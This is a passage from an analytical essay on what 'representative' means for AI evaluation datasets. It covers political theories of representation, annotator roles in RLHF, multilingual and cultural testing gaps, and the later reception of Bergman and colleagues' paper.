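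Calling data "representative" can also lead people to trust it more than they should. Chasalow and Levy describe how George Gallup advertised his opinion polls in the 1930s and 1940s as "sampling referenda" that would restore the voice of the common man. The polls also served businesses, the media and political parties, and one historian suggests that they included too few African Americans, immigrants, women and people on low incomes. Chasalow and Levy see a similar danger in "participation-washing", in which a company gains legitimacy by calling its decision-making representative while merely using the people who take part.

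An evaluator can even turn someone into a representative without her knowledge. The philosopher Wendy Salkin, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, argues that this happens whenever an audience treats a person as speaking for a group. A developer who asks one expert about Mozambican Portuguese, and takes her answers as the view of Mozambicans, has done it. Salkin would permit this only if four conditions hold:

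- it is reasonable to believe that the expert knows enough to speak for the group;
- she is willing to do so;
- the group has authorised her, or would;
- any presumption against treating her this way has been answered.

Someone whose post was scraped is in a different position, because the developer uses the post as an example of how people write, not as a report of what others think. He is like the farmers who reported only on their own farms, except that the farmers had volunteered.

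Acceptance has limits as a standard. Critics quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy call theories like Saward's a "normative dead end", because if representatives shape what people want, the people's approval can't show that the representatives did right. The problem is simpler for an evaluation. Mozambicans might happily accept a test set without realising that it omits a kind of abuse they will meet next year, so someone still has to ask whether the test is good for them.

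### Whose interests

Bergman and colleagues come closest to the substantive view in their agenda for future research. They want evaluators to examine the model's effects as well as the people in the data, and to take particular care of communities with "the least ability to absorb the harms of errors". Their suggestion of stricter error limits for politically unstable countries also fits this view. Resemblance alone could not justify those limits, since two countries with equally varied hate speech might need different limits if mistakes do more harm in one of them.

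But Bergman et al. also admit that improving a product's evaluation ultimately benefits the people who own, build and release the product, which is notable in a paper written mostly by employees of an AI company. Often users and developers have the same interests. Mozambican users and the developer, for instance, both want fewer mistakes. Their interests differ when people object to the product itself. For example, a face recognition test that covers every group well helps the police identify people from every group, including some who don't want the system to work.

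An evaluator who wants to serve a community still has to decide whether to follow its wishes or her own judgement. Political theorists call a representative who follows the community's wishes a *delegate* and one who follows her own judgement a *trustee*. Edmund Burke defended trustees in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a representative betrays them if he sacrifices his judgement to their opinion. Suppose a minority in Mozambique asks the developer to leave its posts out of the test because it fears the government could obtain them. The developer believes that a detector not tested on them will wrongly delete many of the minority's posts. A delegate would leave the posts out, but a trustee might include them.

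Pitkin thinks each side of this old dispute is partly right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that a representative must act in people's interest while responding to their wishes, and that the two should not be in serious, persistent conflict. This leaves the developer some room for judgement, such as which insults to test and how many examples to collect. But it is hard to see how a developer could represent the minority by taking their posts against a standing refusal. Saward makes a more basic objection: delegates and trustees both need to know what people's interests are, and every account of those interests is a contestable claim.

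An experiment with language models illustrates the risk in being a trustee. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had four models vote on policy proposals on behalf of 100 invented Americans. As delegates, the models predicted how each person would vote. As trustees, they estimated how much a "yes" and a "no" would benefit the person in the short and the long term. In one version, the value of each vote was

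$$U = \alpha\, u_{\text{short}} + (1-\alpha)\, u_{\text{long}},$$

where α is the weight on the short term, and the model chose the vote with the higher *U*. Another version divided the next 30 years into five-year periods and discounted the later ones.

On contested issues, trustees who gave most weight to the long term moved towards the model's own opinion, the answer it gave when it had no voter to represent. For GPT-4o, the share of votes that matched this opinion rose from 63% to 83%. Average support for increasing immigration rose from 59% to 92%. On issues where experts largely agree, the trustees moved towards the experts' view, and support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%.

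Fulay and colleagues present the second result as a potential benefit of trustees, to weigh against the bias in the first. But the models' own opinions already matched the experts' on all of those issues, so a drift towards the model's opinion could explain both results. The experiment can't show how human evaluators behave, but they face a similar risk of favouring their own opinions. A developer who thinks she knows a community's interests better than its members do might ask when her view of those interests last differed from her own preferences.

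### A ladder of representation

Bergman and colleagues suggest one way to rank how much power an evaluation gives people. They imagine a "ladder of representation" similar to Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "A Ladder of Citizen Participation", which runs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. The ladder of representation starts with exclusion and invisibility, followed by objectification and tokenism, then nuanced inclusion of a community, and finally sovereignty and control. Bergman and colleagues call representation as data in an evaluation "the bare-minimum".

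They give the ladder only a few lines and don't explain how to tell the rungs apart. In the hate speech case, a developer who counts the same 50 Mozambican posts nineteen times would presumably be on the tokenism rung, and one who builds the Mozambican part of the test with Mozambicans' advice would be on the inclusion rung. Control would require more, such as letting Mozambicans set the acceptable error rate and block the release if the detector exceeds it.

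Bergman, Agnew and Rauh, three of the paper's authors, held a workshop called *Envisioning Equitable Representation in ML Evaluation* a few weeks before the conference, recorded on 27 April 2023. They called for participatory techniques "with distributed power mechanisms" and asked how people would have to change the way they build datasets "to shift power". "Representation in AI Evaluations" has the same aim but doesn't describe such a mechanism.

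Another flaw in the ladder is that it ranks a community that refused to be included as low as one that evaluators ignored. If the developer does as the Mozambican minority asks and leaves out its posts, the minority is absent from the test set, which puts it on the lowest rung. Yet it made that decision itself, as communities on the highest rung are supposed to do. Bergman and colleagues accept that some communities will not want anyone to collect their data under any circumstances. Their ladder therefore needs a way to distinguish refusal from neglect, because the dataset alone doesn't show the difference.

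## Annotators, general-purpose models and later research

Bergman and colleagues write about the data in a test set and leave most questions about the people who label it to future research. But bad labels can hide a fault as easily as missing posts can. Suppose the developer of the Portuguese hate speech detector collects 500 varied posts from Mozambique and hires Brazilians to mark the hateful ones. The Brazilians don't know some of the local insults and mislabel 50 posts. A detector that judges exactly as these Brazilians do would score 100%, although Mozambicans would say it was right about only 90% of the posts.

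Bergman and colleagues give one paragraph to the subject, and in it they warn that hiring diverse annotators may not be enough. A developer who hires Mozambican annotators, the obvious remedy, may still not get their judgement, because annotators can report only what the task allows. The question may be ambiguous, or the software may force them through a fixed series of choices with no way to skip a post or discuss it with a colleague.

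### What annotators are for

The developer also has to decide why she wants other people's judgement. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that AI companies rarely make this clear. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models, people compare a model's possible answers. The developers combine these comparisons, train a second model to predict them, and use its scores to adjust the first model.

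In what Coyne calls the extension model, annotators answer as the designers would if they had the time. Designers who disagree with an annotator can overrule her. The clearest example is OpenAI's InstructGPT project of 2022. Its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they counted it against applicants for annotator jobs if the applicants agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

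In the evidence model, an annotator's judgement gives the designers a reason to change their minds. It can be evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or about a community's views, such as whether people in Maputo find a word offensive. Coyne places Anthropic's early work in this model because its researchers let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not select workers for agreeing with one another.

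In the authority model, annotators settle a question because of who they are, somewhat like a small legislature. Coyne doesn't think a lone annotator has this authority, but a group might if its members are a random or representative selection of the public and the company has agreed to give their decisions weight.

These roles call for different people and different arithmetic:

| Role of annotators | Whom to choose | How to check their answers | How to combine their answers |
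|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Compare them with the designers' answers or with each other | Usually a single yes or no |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Compare them with each other | Usually a single yes or no |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people sensitive to those views | Don't penalise disagreement, which may be real | The share who said yes |
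| Authority | A random, representative group | Don't penalise disagreement | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

If eight Brazilians and two Mozambicans judge a post from Maputo and only the Mozambicans call it hateful, a developer who uses annotators to extend her own judgement may dismiss those two labels as noise. If she wants to know whether a word in the post is a slur in Mozambique, only the two Mozambicans can tell her, so the majority is irrelevant. If she wants to give the annotators authority, she first has to decide whether Brazilians should have any say over what Mozambicans post to each other. A sample representative of all Portuguese speakers would give the Brazilians most of the votes.

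Coyne also distinguishes a diverse pool of annotators, which has a wide range of relevant differences, from a representative one, which roughly matches the population. A representative pool is the natural choice for estimating what a community thinks, but diversity matters more for discovering harms, because the people a harm affects may be the only ones who can anticipate it. Bergman and colleagues similarly preferred data that covered many kinds of hate speech to data that matched each country's share of the posts.

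Most of this carries over from training to evaluation, since a test also needs people to judge posts and a rule for combining their judgements. The wording of the question matters in both. An annotator who is asked "Does this break our policy?" may try to guess what the company wants. If she is asked "Would most people in Maputo find this hateful?", she gives evidence about a community, and if she is asked "Should the platform remove this?", she makes a decision herself. A developer who asks only "Is this hateful?" may get a mixture of all three kinds of answer and be unable to tell them apart.

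Authority carries over less easily from training to evaluation. A company that trains a model on annotators' answers acts on those answers, but it can ignore a test score. Annotators would therefore have authority over an evaluation only if the developer had promised to act on the results, for example by letting a Mozambican panel block the release.

Even then, it isn't clear that the panel would represent Mozambicans in Pitkin's formalistic sense. Coyne accepts that nobody votes for annotators and that only the designers consent to their authority, and bases the rest of the case on random selection. Pitkin denied that resembling people authorises someone to represent them. The developer's promise would usefully bind the developer, but Mozambicans outside the panel would not have asked its members to speak for them.

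A company can also claim one model while using another. For example, it might drop every Mozambican annotator who disagreed with the company's labels, then announce that Mozambicans had judged its detector. Coyne compares this to laundering, because the company appears to pass some of its responsibility to the annotators while keeping control.

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing a model for each. Judging offensiveness requires evidence about a community's views, because offensiveness depends on community standards. Deciding whether a chatbot should take a side in a political controversy requires authority. The developer of the hate speech detector probably needs both, because she has to learn what Mozambicans find hateful and then decide which hateful posts the detector should remove.

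### Testing a model that has no domain

Unlike the hate speech detector, which has a single task, a general-purpose model might detect hate speech, draft a letter to a landlord and explain a blood test. Subject-domain representation requires the builder to mark out a domain, so Bergman and colleagues conclude that designing anything near a representative evaluation of such a model is "likely infeasible". In a footnote, they suggest that one could argue that nobody can show that a general-purpose system exists, since nobody can build a fully general test.

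The footnote's standard is too strict. No test of a street-sign reader includes every sign in every light, and Bergman and colleagues still think such a test can be good enough. The main claim is more convincing, but whether it holds depends on what the test is for. A random sample of real conversations could show how well a model does in everyday use without anyone listing everything people use it for. But as with the hate speech detector, such a sample would find few rare failures.

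Finding those failures means testing every use for every group. Covering the 80 groups of Portuguese speakers described earlier required 40,000 labelled posts for one task, so a hundred such tasks would require four million.

Cost alone may not be a lasting obstacle, because language models can now write test questions and grade the answers. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal et al., 2024) describes this as a quick way to cover more risks, but warns that models built on the same base may share blind spots and amplify them. The problem is worse in languages with little data. In a keynote talk, *Towards Representative, Trustworthy and Scalable Multilingual, Multi-cultural Evaluation*, Sitaram (2025) advised caution about using models as judges in these languages, because several studies had found that they agree poorly with human evaluators. A developer who uses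 a model to judge Mozambican Portuguese could therefore have little reason to trust the scores.

Companies test general-purpose models in many languages. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025), in *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, point out that the release reports for GPT-4, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 all included multilingual tests. But their survey of 106 articles on social bias in multilingual models ends by suggesting how to make this research more inclusive and more appropriate across cultures. Sitaram likewise said that multilingual tests covered very few languages, dialects and cultures, and were often translations of English tests centred on the United States.

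Translating a test changes its language but not its domain. An American hate speech test translated into Portuguese would contain Portuguese words for American insults. It probably wouldn't cover whether the model recognizes that a word for a queue in Lisbon can be a slur in São Paulo. This only partly supports Bergman and colleagues, because it shows that existing tests fall short, not that no test could succeed, and test builders with more funding could write tests locally.

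Rauh and colleagues give a better idea of what happens when nobody defines a domain. They reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations of generative AI published in English between January 2018 and mid-December 2023. Ninety-five dealt with representation and toxicity, and 23% of those measured bias by testing how models associate two genders with occupations, such as whether a model assumes that a nurse is a woman. They found only four evaluations of audio output and none of video. The field was still in its early years, and newer evaluations may have filled some of these gaps.

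The popular focus on gender and occupation in bias evaluations began with two datasets, Winogender and WinoBias. Researchers built them to find bias in coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a word like "she" refers to. Others then reused the datasets to measure bias in large language models in general, and developers of image generators took up the same idea. Rauh and colleagues object that a narrow test has come to stand for social bias as a whole, leaving out religion, disability, age and much else. The builders of these later evaluations did have a domain, which they took from coreference resolution.

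Their alternative is to imagine specific uses of the model, beginning with the riskiest, and test each one. A tester might follow the steps a patient would take to get medical advice from a chatbot. After release, the company would check how people use the model and adjust the tests. No single evaluation can cover every use, but a builder could apply subject-domain representation within each of these narrower tests. She could then claim that the model gives good medical advice to Mozambicans in Portuguese, but not that it works for everyone. Bergman and colleagues recommend something similar when they say that their framework can help developers report a test's limits.

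European law also ties representation to a purpose. For systems classed as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants, Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" in view of the intended purpose. Developers must also consider the people "in relation to whom" they intend the system to be used, a phrase broad enough to include applicants as well as recruiters. This resembles the paper's preference for data subjects over users. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose to measure its data against.

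### When counting comes too early

Generative models raise a further difficulty, because evaluating them means judging pictures and text that nobody has made before. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, argue that the usual scores are too "thin" for judging how a model portrays a culture. They take the term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink records that someone closed one eye, while a thick description explains what the wink meant, for instance that the person was flirting or sharing a joke.

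The researchers worked with 37 people, 15 in India and 11 each in Pakistan and Sri Lanka. Each participant wrote prompts about their own culture, such as one for a group of Punjabi women in front of a particular mosque in Lahore. The researchers generated the images, and each participant commented on whether theirs were good representations. The researchers deliberately left "good" and "representation" undefined. The participants then met in workshops of about four hours to discuss the images and try new prompts.

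Qadri and colleagues sorted what people noticed into five dimensions:

- incorrectness, such as a badly drawn Lotus Tower, a landmark in Sri Lanka;
- missingness, such as a set of images of Sri Lanka, an island, without a single beach;
- specificity, such as a sari from the wrong region of India;
- coherence, such as people boating at a Sikh temple where nobody would do so;
- connotation, such as a stereotype of Pakistani men suggested by giving all of them beards.

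A thin score works for the Lotus Tower, because there is only one and anyone can compare the image with a photograph, but it works badly for connotation. An annotator who sees a single picture of a bearded Pakistani man has no reason to mark it down. The participant who complained that "everyone has beards in these photos" was judging the whole set. He would have missed the fault if he had rated one image at a time, as annotators usually do.

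The categories can also mean different things in different places. A developer might count women in hijabs to check that a model shows religious diversity, but that count would go up as the portrayal of Kashmir, where most people are Muslim, got worse. A participant from Kashmir said this kind of diversity "might actually be monotony in my area". She wanted to see Muslim women without hijabs, and women who weren't Muslim.

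Qadri and colleagues want thick evaluations to complement thin ones, so counting still has a place. Once the workshop participants have pointed out the beards, anyone can count them, and a later test could check whether the proportion is plausible. The workshops are most useful before the counting starts, when nobody yet knows what to count. Qadri and colleagues' proposal also fits the design step of subject-domain representation, in which the builder consults communities, though they would have participants help create the measures too. Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026) pursue a related idea in *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, where stakeholders help check measures of representational harm.

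Members of a community can still disagree in a workshop. In Pakistan, one participant said that the images should show the culture "as opposed to a small minority of women" who wore Western clothes. Another replied that all the images showed the same culture and that one in four could show a more modern woman. Some participants also learned about their own country from each other. People from Skardu described ten days of Nauroz celebrations, including egg contests, and another participant said she had never heard of the festival in Lahore or Karachi.

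Discussion can also change people's opinions, and whether that is good depends on the evaluator's purpose. An evaluator who wants evidence of what Pakistanis think should record participants' views before the discussion, since most Pakistanis won't attend a workshop, but one who wants participants to make a decision should probably let them talk first. Qadri and colleagues gave participants an individual task followed by a group discussion, though they analysed the comments for themes and didn't measure how much opinions changed.

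The study is good evidence that people judge images by more than accuracy. It is weaker evidence that workshops find more faults than ordinary annotation, because it had no comparison group annotating the same images. The researchers don't claim that the five dimensions hold outside South Asia or for text. They also acknowledge that the method takes time and doesn't scale easily, which matters for a company that releases a new model every few months.

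### What became of the paper

In June 2026, three years after "Representation in AI Evaluations" appeared, Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, listed only 14 works that cited it. The real number is probably higher, because Crossref counts only the references that publishers send it.

Rauh and colleagues cite the paper twice, but five of the sixteen also co-wrote it, so the citations are weak evidence of its influence on others. They cite it for the point that any evaluation covers only some of the ways a risk can appear, and again when they urge care in adding more groups to a test, since careless inclusion can burden or objectify people. They don't use subject-domain representation, but they do spell out a demand that the earlier paper left vague. They argue that a threshold for "safe enough" is legitimate only if it comes from a suitable process, such as a democratic institution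 or fair deliberation that centres the people affected.

Other researchers have taken up the same questions without citing the paper. Coyne asks whether unrepresentative annotators are an instrumental or an intrinsic problem, and says researchers have undertheorised the matter. Bergman and colleagues had drawn this distinction for data at the same conference three years earlier. Qadri and colleagues cite Chasalow and Levy instead when they discuss the ambiguity of "representation".

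Qadri and colleagues do cite *STELA* (2024), which shares some authors with the 2023 paper. In that study, Bergman, Nahema Marchal and colleagues held discussions with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States about how language models should behave. Qadri and colleagues value it for showing how deliberation can bring out the reasons behind people's views. Participants could give those reasons, unlike people whose posts a developer scrapes, so *STELA* goes some way towards the fuller participation that the 2023 paper called for.

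In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (2024), Agnew, Bergman and colleagues reviewed proposals to replace human participants in research and AI development with language models. Supporters hope to cut costs and make data more diverse. Agnew and colleagues argue that the proposals conflict with the values behind working with human participants, including representation and inclusion.

Coyne's distinctions help show how far the objection applies. A model told to answer as a Mozambican could extend a developer's judgement to thousands of posts. It might also supply evidence of what Mozambicans think, if someone had checked its answers against those of real Mozambicans. It could not hold authority on their behalf, because that depends on who the annotators are. But people can keep that authority while a model does the labelling. Coyne describes Collective Constitutional AI, in which a representative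 group of people chooses the principles and a model applies them. Similarly, a panel of Mozambicans could write the rules for what counts as hateful, let a model label the posts, and check a sample themselves.
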